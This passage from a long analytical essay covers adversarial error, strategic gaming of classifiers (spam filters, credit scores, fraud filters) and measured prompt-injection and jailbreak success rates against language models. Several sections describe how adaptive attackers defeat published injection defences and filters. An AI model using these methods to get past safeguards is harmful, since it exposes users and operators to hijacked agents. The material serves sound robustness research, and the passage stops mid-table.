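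*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this relation to connect errors in random noise with deliberately constructed ones. The flat boundary doesn't exaggerate the danger, because by the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which the paper applies, no other shape of error region with the same probability keeps errors further from a typical noisy input. If one noisy input in a million is an error, at least half of all noisy inputs lie within 4.75 standard deviations of an error.

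Making a system much more reliable in noise moves the boundary only a little farther away. An error rate of 1% corresponds to a distance of 2.33 standard deviations, and a rate of one in a billion to 6.0. Reducing the error rate a thousandfold, from one in a million to one in a billion, adds just 1.25 standard deviations.

Few users control every feature. An applicant can reword a résumé but can't easily alter the dates that a former employer will confirm. *Robustness of Classifiers* (2016), by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, covers the range between pure chance and full control. When an attacker can move in only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $n$, the shortest successful step grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{n/m}$. In the example, the distance goes up tenfold with 100 of the 10,000 directions, to 47.5, which is still less than half the length of ordinary noise. With four directions,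 it goes up to about 237. Preventing users from changing some features therefore helps, but an operator has to restrict nearly all of them before the attacker's advantage disappears.

The picture is only a rough model of a bank or an employer. Payment records don't vary like Gaussian noise, and a change that is small in the model may be hard to make if it means opening an account in another country. The calculation also doesn't show which direction to move in. A user who doesn't know the direction and tries random changes has a one-in-a-million chance of success with each one. To do better, he needs either inside knowledge of the system or enough attempts to learn from its answers.

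### Repeated attempts

The earlier calculation for a fraudster who tries 20 clerks also works for repeated attempts on one system. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

For $p$ = 0.5%, this comes to 39% within 100 tries and 92% within 500. The chance passes 50% on the 139th try. An operator who closes an account after three failures limits the chance of success to 1.5% per account, but an attacker with a hundred stolen cards still has 300 tries and a 78% chance of succeeding at least once.

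A failure rate of half a per cent is realistic for a language model under attack. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes test results for Claude Opus 5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in July 2026. The results come from the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model. In prompt injection, someone places text in a document to make a language model that reads it do what they want. Against the previous model, Opus 4.8, these attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with a single attempt and 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Against Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% and 2.0%.

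Both 15-attempt figures are lower than the formula predicts, and the difference grows with more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the results that Gray Swan, an AI security testing firm, got for an earlier model. VentureBeat gives figures from the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, measured when that model operated a computer through its screen.

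| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

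The most likely explanation is that some cases are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance per try in half of all cases and no chance in the rest. The average is 0.5%, as before, but the chance of success within 100 tries is 32% instead of 39%, and it never exceeds 50% however many tries the attacker makes. If the chance varies between cases but stays fixed within each one, the formula always overestimates success over repeated tries, because more of the later tries are spent on the harder cases. In the extreme case, a system always gives the same answer to the same input, so resending a failed input cannot succeed.

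This is more reassuring to someone concerned about one particular account or document than to an operator with many of them, because an attacker who doesn't care which target he hits can give up on the hard ones and try others.

An attacker can also learn from earlier attempts. Someone who changes his approach after each failure may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first, and after one success he knows what works. In 1,000 attempts against a system with a 0.5% error rate, about five succeed if the errors are random. If the attacker has the same 0.5% chance of finding an exploit on each try, and can then repeat it without fail, the expected number of successes is about 800. A developer would have measured the same error rate beforehand in both cases.

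### The gap on a standard test

RobustBench, a ranking of image-recognition models, is the longest-running public comparison of accuracy on ordinary data and under attack. Its best-known list uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as cats and lorries. The attacker may change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which a person would barely notice.

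In the ranking as of April 2026, a model with ordinary training correctly classified 94.78% of unaltered photographs and none of the attacked ones. The leading hardened model correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered photographs and 73.71% of attacked ones. Even for this model, the error rate was more than four times as high under attack, at about 26% compared with 6%.

Another entry classifies 93.79% of unaltered photographs correctly, slightly more than the leader, but only 0.26% under attack. Anyone choosing between the two models by their ordinary accuracy would therefore pick the one more vulnerable to attack.

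Hardening has worked up to a point. An entry from 2018 classified 44.04% of attacked pictures correctly, compared with 73.71% for the leader. But *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 hardened models on this list, all published between 2018 and 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists a 2024 model first. After years of work on very small pictures and one precisely defined attack, the best entry still gets about one attacked picture in four wrong.

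### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A measured error rate under attack depends on how hard the tester tried to find errors. $R_A$ is defined by the worst input in $A(x)$, and no tester can check every input in that set. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound, since a better attacker may find errors that the tester missed. RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of four attack methods. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, also invites outsiders to submit attacks designed for particular models, so that developers don't just learn to pass AutoAttack.

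One model answered correctly 71.28% of the time under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% when evaluators added attacks prepared on a related model. Another model's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

The difference is far larger for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks (prompts with which users get a model to produce something its developer forbids) and prompt injection. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Many of their tests reused fixed lists of attacks that had worked on earlier models, and others ran a general-purpose attack program without adjusting it to the defence.

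In the retests, a program or a person tried an input on the defended model, scored the result and used the score to choose the next input. Some attacks used the model's internal numbers, some used another language model to suggest and revise the inputs, and more than 500 people took part in an online competition. The team picked the approach that seemed most likely to beat each defence. Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a standard set of attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, which screens text before the model reads it, did better than the other filters but still let through 71% of attacks.

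These figures show that a defence can have an attack success rate near zero against old attacks and near 100% against new ones. They don't rank the defences, because the researchers followed each defence's original test procedure and the procedures differ. They also don't estimate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, since the attackers in these tests had plenty of computing power and often detailed feedback. The automated attacks weren't the strongest available. On a selected subset of the tests, one of the programs succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded every time.

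Developers' figures often mix the two kinds of test. VentureBeat compares OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks, 0.963, with a figure from Anthropic for attacks on a browser-using model. OpenAI's score means that 3.7% of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 also gives a 3.70% attack success rate without added safeguards, but that rate comes from a browser test where the attacker adapts to what the model does, so the two numbers aren't comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) has since reported that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, and it describes training a model to act as the attacker instead.

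Attacks don't always succeed more often in longer conversations. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 language models with single messages and with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. The attack success rate rose from 2.7% for single messages to 24.7% for conversations with GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.3% with Gemini 3 Pro, but it fell from 64.9% to 30.9% with Amazon's Nova Micro.

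An attacker who may send several messages can stop after one, so the best multi-message attacker can't do worse than the best single-message attacker. The Nova result must therefore reflect the particular attacks that Cisco chose, or chance. The 1,456 conversations were spread over 15 models, which left only about 97 for each. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that the single-message and multi-message tests also ranked the models differently. A buyer is safest using the worse of the two figures for each model.

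### How strong an attacker should a test assume?

Many of these experiments give the attacker advantages that thieves and job applicants lack. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics. Computing a gradient here means using a model's internal numbers to find which small change would do most to cause an error. Hardly anyone outside a laboratory can do that to a bank's fraud filter. The researchers conclude that security practitioners have given low priority to defences from the research literature because of this mismatch between experiments and real attacks. They call for precise descriptions of the attacker that take costs into account.

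They are right about the attackers, and the mathematics can accommodate the point. Let $c(x, x')$ be what it costs a user to submit $x'$ instead of $x$, in money, time or risk of being caught, and let $B$ be the most that the user would spend. The allowed changes are then

$$A_B(x) = \{x' : c(x, x') \leq B\}$$

Leaving the input unchanged uses none of the attacker's budget $B$, so $x$ is still in the set and the risk under attack still can't be lower than the ordinary risk. As $B$ shrinks, the risk under attack falls or stays the same. An operator can plot this risk against $B$ and read the part of the curve that matches its actual users.

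But a realistic set of changes also includes some that laboratory tests exclude. RobustBench's attacker can adjust every pixel precisely but may not crop the photograph or draw a line across it, though both are easy to do. A test can therefore allow attackers too much in one respect and too little in another. The digit-recognition model described earlier, for example, withstood its designers' chosen attack but failed after a few randomly drawn lines. If real attackers keep to simple tactics, it may be partly because those tactics are enough.

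In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what a more limited attacker can do to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as paying a bill or sending a message. The attacker can post text where the agent will read it, such as in a hotel review, and can see only whether the text worked. He doesn't know which defence the agent has, and can't inspect the model or see what the user asked for. He may use a commercial language model to help revise the text, and gets six rounds of revision for each goal.

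In tests on agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, the PIGuard filter stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks but let through 28.0% of the revised ones. Another filter, DataFilter, let through 12.6% of the fixed attacks and 33.4% of the revised ones. Nasr and colleagues reported a much higher rate for PIGuard, 71%, against a stronger attacker. The tests differed in other ways too, so the attacker's strength may not explain the whole difference.

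PIGuard let through only 4.6% of the revised attacks when the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Defences that restrict an agent's actions regardless of what it reads mostly held up better than filters that look for suspicious wording. In a few tests, the revised attacks succeeded less often than the fixed ones, partly because Ma and colleagues required each new text to differ from the starting texts.

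The rates also varied with the task. PIGuard failed 17.3% of the time when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54.2% when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document asked for. The error rate under attack is an average across tasks, so an attacker who can choose which tasks to target will succeed more often than that average.

People without access to a model's internals have also attacked models successfully. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a competition in spring 2025 in which nearly 2,000 participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 language models. About 62,000 attacks (3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed at least once in every category of the test. The researchers found little connection between a model's general ability and its security.

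More recent models are much harder to attack, though the improvement is uneven. Opus 5's system card reports a Gray Swan benchmark in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives later Gray Swan figures, also for 15 attempts, which range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model anyone can download and run. An employer building a résumé screener would take a very different risk with one of these two models than with the other.

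In the best result so far, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is real progress, since Opus 4.8 without added safeguards had failed 31.5% of the time in Anthropic's browser test. But if the 129 trials were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making 30 independent attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the ones Anthropic tried, whereas an adaptive attacker will look for different ones.

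## How users study a system and adapt to it

An adaptive attacker has to learn something about a system to do better than guessing. The team that beat KataGo could run KataGo's network as often as it liked, and the researchers who retested published defences could score every attempt, but a loan applicant can do neither. The third premise is that people keep finding errors as the operator changes the system. Whether that holds outside the laboratory depends on how much ordinary users can learn and how easily.

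### Where users get their information

Sometimes the operator tells users how it makes decisions. In countries with centralized college admissions, for example, universities often publish the cutoff scores of past years, as Shao, Xie and Yang note in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025).

Explaining a refusal also reveals something about how the system decides. If a bank tells a woman that it turned her down because her credit cards were nearly at their limits, she knows what to change, though not by how much. If the bank gives her a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change that would have reversed the decision, she also learns the amount.

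Other people experiment. A spammer can open an account with the email provider he wants to fool, send himself messages and see which ones arrive. Someone who can't test the real system may practise on a similar one, as Go players did when they practised the ring trick on KataGo and then used it against other programs.

Most users probably rely on what others have found out. American credit-scoring formulas are secret, yet the internet is full of advice on raising a credit score, as Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) point out in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. A German crowdsourcing project asked people to donate their data so that it could reconstruct the secret formula behind SCHUFA credit scores.

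Sharing a trick matters because an operator normally applies the same rule to everyone. Suppose a trick takes $5,000 worth of time and failed applications to find, and is worth $200 to each person who uses it. Nobody would do the research just for their own use, but 26 users together gain more than it costs, and later users only need to hear about the trick. A rule that decides a million cases therefore attracts research that no single applicant would pay for.

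People can copy a trick without understanding it. In *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) model applicants who look for similar people the system has already accepted and make themselves resemble them, so each acceptance gives others an example to copy. The model is theoretical, but it describes what people do when they ask a successful friend for a copy of her application.

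### When faking is worth the money

Strategic classification got its standard form from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. They describe a game with two moves. The decision-maker first commits to a rule $f$, which accepts or refuses each set of features $x$. The user then sees the rule and may submit $x'$ instead of $x$, at a cost $c(x, x')$. If a favourable decision is worth $g$ to her and the rule would refuse her as she is, she makes the change when

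$$g > c(x, x')$$

where $x'$ is the cheapest input that the rule accepts. Otherwise she leaves her features alone. Write $\Delta(x)$ for whatever she ends up submitting and $h(x)$ for the correct decision on her original features. The decision-maker wants the rule that maximises

$$P\big(f(\Delta(x)) = h(x)\big)$$

or the share of correct decisions after everyone has adapted. The risk under attack in the previous section assumed that everybody tries to cause an error. Here users only want to be accepted, and they stop when the price gets too high.

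Suppose a loan is worth $1,000 to each applicant, and each faked point on a credit score costs $20. Applicants would fake up to 50 points, assuming they go ahead even when they would only break even. The lender wants to accept people with a true score of 600 or more, but if it sets the bar at 600, everyone with a true score of 550 or more gets the loan. If it raises the bar to 650, someone with a true score of 599 would have to pay $1,020 to reach it, so unqualified applicants stop faking.

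| True score | Bar at 600 | Bar at 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | Refused | Refused |
| 550 to 599 | Fakes up to 50 points, wrongly accepted | Refused |
| 600 to 649 | Accepted at no cost | Pays $20 to $1,000 to be accepted |
| 650 and above | Accepted at no cost | Accepted at no cost |

The higher bar makes every decision correct, but only because qualified applicants have started faking. If their scores are spread evenly between 600 and 649, they spend an average of $510 each to get a loan they deserved anyway. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) describes the same effect, in which people the decision-maker could have recognised as fully qualified must make an extra effort because others might cheat.

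The lender also needs to know what faking costs. If someone finds a way to fake points for $10 each, applicants can afford 100 of them, and a bar of 650 again lets in everyone from 550 up. Moving the bar to 700 fixes this if everyone has the cheap method, but no single bar works if only some applicants have it. At 700, an applicant with a score of 640 who still pays $20 a point would have to spend $1,200, so she gives up and the lender loses a good customer.

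With many features instead of one score, finding the best rule can be much harder. Hardt and colleagues prove that for some cost functions, finding even a good approximation is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known and probably none exists. But they give an efficient method for "separable" costs of the form $c(x, y) = \max\{0,\, c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$, where the user's cost is the value of the target minus the value of what she already has, or zero if that difference is negative. The loan fits this form, since moving from score $x$ to a higher score $y$ costs $20y - 20x$ dollars.

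In a test with simulated manipulation, using spam reviews from the Brazilian social network Apontador, the method was more accurate than a standard classifier. This was true even with only a little gaming and only roughly correct assumptions about how hard it is to game the system.

### Lessons from spam

The idea of treating classification as a game is older than the loan example. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) applied it to email at a time when spammers were already padding their messages with innocent words. The filter used naive Bayes, which in effect scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total is too high. The simulated spammer had access to all the scores. It gained 20 units for each message that got through and lost one for each word it added, so it would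 add at most 20 words to a message.

One experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the spammer left them unchanged and all 481 when he added words to them. It wrongly blocked two legitimate messages in each case, so a provider that checked only how the filter treated legitimate mail would have seen no change.

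Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that allows for the disguise. For each incoming message $x'$, it considers which spam messages the spammer would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x:\, A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam})$$

Here $A(x)$ is the message that the spammer sends in place of $x$. The new filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms, it missed 164 spam messages, while the old filter missed 408. These are excellent results, but they relied heavily on information about the spammer. The new filter was given his costs and the fact that he had designed his disguise for the old filter.

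Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that a spammer knows a filter's whole rule, and asked how many test messages he would need to learn enough to get past it. Their spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. Without trying to reconstruct the filter, he changes the accepted message step by step towards his sales pitch. He undoes any difference from the pitch that isn't needed to pass the filter, and replaces two differences with one where the filter still accepts the result. Lowd and Meek prove that when no such step is left, his message has at most twice as many changes from the original pitch as the minimum needed to pass.

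They tried this on two filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, giving the attacker lists of ordinary English words to test. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000, for the easier filter and a list of 1,000 random words, to 261,000, for the harder filter and a 23,000-word dictionary. The worst run took nearly 6.5 million. The disguises typically needed at most 17% more word changes than the minimum. In 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attacker found no word that made a difference, and the medians exclude those runs. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could usually get past this by starting from a different pair of messages, and that knowledge of spam would greatly reduce the number of tests needed.

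How hard a rule is to learn depends on its form. A cutoff on a single score is easy to learn. If 500 fails and 700 passes, each further application can halve the range, and eight are enough to find the cutoff exactly. At the other extreme, Lowd and Meek describe a rule that accepts only two unrelated messages. An attacker who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by an impossibly long search. However, no email provider could use such a filter.

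### Retraining and renewed adaptation

An operator who notices that people are gaming the system usually retrains it on recent data. This works well against ordinary drift, such as a change in shopping habits, because shoppers don't react to the retraining. Dalvi and colleagues point out that methods designed for drift don't account for the fact that an adversary's behaviour depends on the classifier.

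In one study, a spammer and a spam filter took turns adapting to each other for many rounds without reaching a stable state. The spammer padded his messages with the words that looked most innocent to the filter. After retraining on those messages, the filter treated the words as signs of spam, so he switched to others. Once the first words had disappeared from spam, the next retraining made them look innocent again, and he went back to them. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

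*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an even simpler example. Each applicant has two features and can change them by a total distance of at most half a unit. A qualified applicant starts at (0, −1) and an unqualified one at (−0.5, −1). The current rule accepts anyone whose first feature is at least zero, so the qualified applicant passes. The unqualified applicant raises their first feature by half a unit, reaches the same point and passes too.

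The Perceptron, a classic training method that adjusts its rule after every mistake, responds by requiring the two features to add up to at least zero. The new boundary is about 0.71 units from the qualified applicant, too far for her to move, so she is rejected. Correcting that mistake brings back the first rule, and the cycle repeats forever. Yet a third rule, which gives the second feature half weight, would classify both applicants correctly, because the qualified applicant would need to move only 0.45 units to pass, while the unqualified one would need to move 0.89.

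Ahmadi and colleagues also show how to stop the cycle. Their modified training method allows for the distance people may have moved, and it makes only a limited number of mistakes in total, even if the operator doesn't know at the start how far people can move. They prove this for cases where a straight boundary separates the qualified from the unqualified by a clear margin and the ways of cheating stay the same.

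That last assumption is the weak point. In these models the spammer can only add words and the applicant can only move half a unit, and neither can invent a new move. When filters learned to recognise one trick, real spammers switched to another, such as breaking up telltale words with punctuation. KataGo's attackers did much the same after it was retrained. The third premise seems right where users can invent new moves and the reward justifies the effort. If their options are few and stable, as with a six-box form on which a clerk checks five boxes, an operator can probably reach the end of the cycle.

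### Traces in real records

If applicants know that the bar is 600, the model predicts that everyone who fakes will stop at exactly 600, because further points cost money and bring no benefit. The lender's records should therefore show a cluster of applicants at 600 and a gap just below it.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover studied a poverty score that the Colombian government used to decide which households could receive social benefits. Households qualified if their score was below a cutoff. After local officials learned the formula, scores began to cluster just below that cutoff. The clustering was stronger where elections for mayor were more competitive, which suggests that politicians were buying support. So people who understand a rule may manipulate it on behalf of applicants who don't.

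Few people calculate as precisely as the model's applicants. In *Beyond Rational Illusion*, Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) draw on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains, losses and risks. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, they judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and they exaggerate small probabilities. Lv and colleagues cite Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) and Xie and colleagues (2025) as evidence that human manipulation departs substantially from the rational model. They also analyze how ignoring this departure affects a classifier.

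One possible result is over-defence. If every dollar spent on faking feels like two, applicants will fake at most 25 points, and a lender who has raised the bar to 650 is guarding against people who would never have tried. Qualified applicants with scores between 600 and 624 find the effort of reaching 650 too painful and lose their loans. The opposite mistake is under-defence. An applicant who dreads refusal so much that the loan feels worth $1,400 will fake 70 points, and can pass the higher bar with a true score of 580.

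These departures from rationality can therefore help or hurt the operator, and they make the raised bar a riskier remedy than it appears in the table. They weaken the third premise only slightly, because someone who makes a living from fraud has strong reason to calculate carefully.

### Do most users know too little?

Applicants who don't fully know a bank's rule can still try to infer it from other people's results. Ghalme and colleagues simulated this using 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending platform. The simulated applicants saw the features and outcomes of a limited number of others, guessed the rule from those cases and changed their own features accordingly. With 128 cases to learn from, some moved in the right direction and others almost at random. With 1,024, most moved in the right direction, but many stopped short of the boundary for approval.

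The typical applicant, who knows a few dozen outcomes at most, will often gain nothing by trying to adapt to the rule, and may even hurt their own chances. Ghalme and colleagues give an example using loan records from Prosper, which include a social network. One simulated user would have got her loan if she had changed nothing. All but one of the people she could learn from had been refused, so she badly misjudged the rule, altered her features and was refused too.

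Users can adapt to a system even when most of them know little about it, as long as someone finds a trick and the trick has a way to spread. The typical applicant's ignorance gives a lender little protection once a website, a broker or a helpful official explains the trick.

### Does secrecy solve the problem?

One defence against users who exploit their knowledge of a decision rule is to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information leaks and outsiders can infer a rule from its decisions, but they accept that it may turn out to be necessary for some tasks.

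Ghalme and colleagues go further and argue that hiding a rule can make its decisions worse. They define the price of opacity as

$$\text{err}(f, \hat{f}) - \text{err}(f, f)$$

where $\text{err}(f, \hat{f})$ is the error rate of rule $f$ when users respond to their own guess $\hat{f}$, and $\text{err}(f, f)$ is the error rate when they know $f$. A positive price means that the operator would do better to publish.

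In the loan example, suppose the lender has secretly raised the cutoff to 650, while applicants believe it is 630. A qualified applicant with a score of 610 pays $400 to reach 630 and is refused. Another with 640 does nothing because she thinks she is safe, and is also refused. The applicants' guess is only 20 points too low, but the lender refuses every qualified applicant with a score from 600 to 649, all of whom would have passed if the cutoff had been published. Small misjudgements of the rule cause many wrong decisions because so many people end up close to the cutoff.

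On the Prosper data, a classifier designed with Hardt and colleagues' method was roughly 84% accurate when applicants were fully informed, about the same as an ordinary classifier when nobody manipulated anything. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points when applicants had to guess how the classifier worked from a few cases, and it was still about 4 points lower when each applicant had 4,096 cases to learn from. Poorly connected applicants suffered most because they had the least information.

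The applications were real, but the reactions were simulated, and the comparison applies only to a lender who has already raised the bar in the expectation that applicants will clear it. A lender who leaves the bar at 600 and keeps everyone completely ignorant of it will face no manipulation and make no such errors. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which the price of opacity was negative. Their result is a good argument against combining a raised bar with secrecy, which a cautious firm might be tempted to do.

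Shao and colleagues modeled an operator who keeps changing the rule. Users never see the current rule, but they know the earlier ones and respond to a weighted average of them. The latest of these has weight 1, the one before it $\gamma$, the one before that $\gamma^2$ and so on, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the worst cases, the operator makes either about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many mistakes as with a published rule, which is 10 times as many when $\gamma = 0.9$, or $k_{\text{in}}$ times as many. Here $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of starting points from which users can reach the same disguise.

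The first factor comes from users' memory of old rules. Even after the operator has found the right rule, qualified users keep aiming at the old ones and miss, so the operator has to leave the new rule in place until they catch up. The second comes from lost information. A user who knows she can't pass usually leaves her features alone, so the operator sees her real features when it refuses her. But a user who guesses wrong changes her features and fails anyway, so the lender can't tell which refused applications at 630 came from people who really score 610 and which came from people who score 585.

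Both factors describe the hardest cases that Shao and colleagues could construct, so they don't predict an average lender's losses. Users in the model can also see every past rule, which fits published admission cutoffs much better than a bank that has never revealed anything about its rules.

In all these results, secrecy does harm by confusing qualified people who have to adapt to pass. This is often the case in lending and admissions. With card payments, honest shoppers mostly don't study the fraud filter or need to adapt to it, so a bank loses little by keeping it secret, and thieves have to put effort into working out the rule. Lowd and Meek's attacker typically needed thousands of test messages, which a spammer can send for almost nothing. A thief with a hundred stolen cards can't run nearly that many tests, but he won't need to if the rule is a simple limit on payment size.

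## What each kind of error costs

The fourth premise is that errors people find and exploit each do more harm than errors that happen by chance. For example, a thief who has worked out a bank's limit on payment size will use that knowledge where it brings in the most money. Whether manipulation does more harm in total also depends on how often each kind of error happens.

### A filter that misses one fraud in ten

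Suppose a filter screens a million payments, of which 1,000 are frauds of $100 each. The fraudsters know nothing about the filter. It misses 10% of the frauds, so 100 get through and the bank loses $10,000.

A ring of thieves then learns how to get large payments past the filter and sends 500 of $900 each. The filter passes 80% of them, and the bank loses another $360,000. Its total loss is now 37 times what it was, although missed frauds have risen only from 0.01% to 0.05% of payments.

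The bank now misses five times as many frauds as before, and the average missed fraud costs it $740 instead of $100. An error rate measures the extra mistakes but not the extra cost of each. At this rate, 14 attempts by the ring would cost the bank as much as all the ordinary fraud did.

The example leaves out the honest customers whom the filter blocks, so it understates the cost of random error. Suppose the filter blocks 1% of the 999,000 honest payments. If each block costs the bank $2 in phone calls and lost business, the total is about $20,000, which is still less than the ring stole. If each costs $40, because some of those customers move to another bank, the total is almost $400,000, which is more than the ring stole.

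### Why an exploited error usually costs more

Random errors are no more likely to fall on expensive cases than on others, but an attacker can target the expensive ones. If 90% of frauds are for $50 and 10% are for $900, a filter that misses frauds at random loses an average of $135 per miss. A thief who can get any payment through will choose $900. The damage can also exceed the attacker's gain, as when a spammer earns a fraction of a cent from a message that wastes a minute of someone's time.

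Manipulation also pushes errors in one direction. Suppose a lender sets the size of 10,000 loans from estimated incomes, and chance makes each loan too large or too small by about $1,000. Independent errors mostly cancel, and the typical net error grows only with the square root of the number of loans:

$$\$1{,}000 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = \$100{,}000$$

If 10,000 applicants each inflate their income enough to add $1,000 to their loan, the lender lends an extra $10 million. Random errors of the same size would tend to cancel out, because some loans would be too large and others too small. But random error is less harmful in this way only where opposite mistakes offset each other. In fraud detection, for example, blocking an honest customer does not recover the money lost to a missed fraud.

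An exploit also keeps working until somebody notices it. If the ring sends its 500 payments every day and the bank finds out only when customers read their monthly statements, 30 days of losses come to $10.8 million. Random errors can go unnoticed for just as long, but no one is trying to profit by causing more of them.

Finally, a successful exploit can end up in the records as a correct decision. With card fraud, the bank often relabels the payment after the cardholder complains. But a manipulative post that nobody reports stays in the archive as an example of an acceptable post, and a moderation system trained on that archive learns to accept similar posts. Random errors can also stay in the records uncorrected. For example, a lender never finds out whether an applicant it wrongly refused would have repaid.

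### When many institutions use the same model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) discusses the danger of shared weaknesses under "monoculture", in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The word comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin the harvest if every field grows the same crop. Computer security researchers have long used the same comparison.

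An exploit that works on many banks justifies more development, just as a trick that many applicants can use justifies more research. An exploit that costs $50,000 to develop and brings in $30,000 from each bank loses money against a single bank, but makes a profit of $250,000 against ten that use the same filter. Sharing a filter also helps the banks, because a supplier that spots the exploit at one of them can fix the filter for all ten, but it has to do so before the thieves have attacked the other nine.

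Kleinberg and Raghavan study random error and show that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens and the algorithm is more accurate than each firm's own staff. In their model, two firms hire one candidate each. They choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or buy the same algorithmic ranking as its competitor.

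Two firms each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 3, 2 and 1. A recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 59%. If the rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan consider, a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. Each firm then does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their hires are worth a combined 4.47 on average, compared with 4.48 if both use their own recruiters. This is because the firm that hires second uses the same ranking as its competitor, including any mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would have judged the remaining candidates independently.

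The difference is tiny here, and there is some reason to think it stays modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on how much total welfare can be lost in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. It doesn't settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

Total welfare can stay high while a few people do very badly. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same screener and it gives the same answer each time, all five will reject one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) calls this kind of result "outcome homogenization". It can happen without an attacker, so relying on one shared system is a reason to worry about both random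 error and manipulation.

### The break-even point

Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that people have manipulated. Let $e_a$ be the system's error rate on those inputs and $L_a$ the average loss from each error, and let $e_b$ and $L_b$ be the same quantities for everything else. Manipulation does more harm than random error when

$$\alpha\, e_a L_a > (1-\alpha)\, e_b L_b$$

or, solving for $\alpha$, when

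$$\alpha > \frac{e_b L_b}{e_a L_a + e_b L_b}$$

With the error rates from the earlier mixture, 60% and 2%, and losses of $500 and $50, the right-hand side is 1/301. Manipulation therefore does more harm once it makes up about 0.33% of inputs. The losses matter as much as the error rates:

| Loss per manipulated error | Loss per random error | Break-even share of manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|
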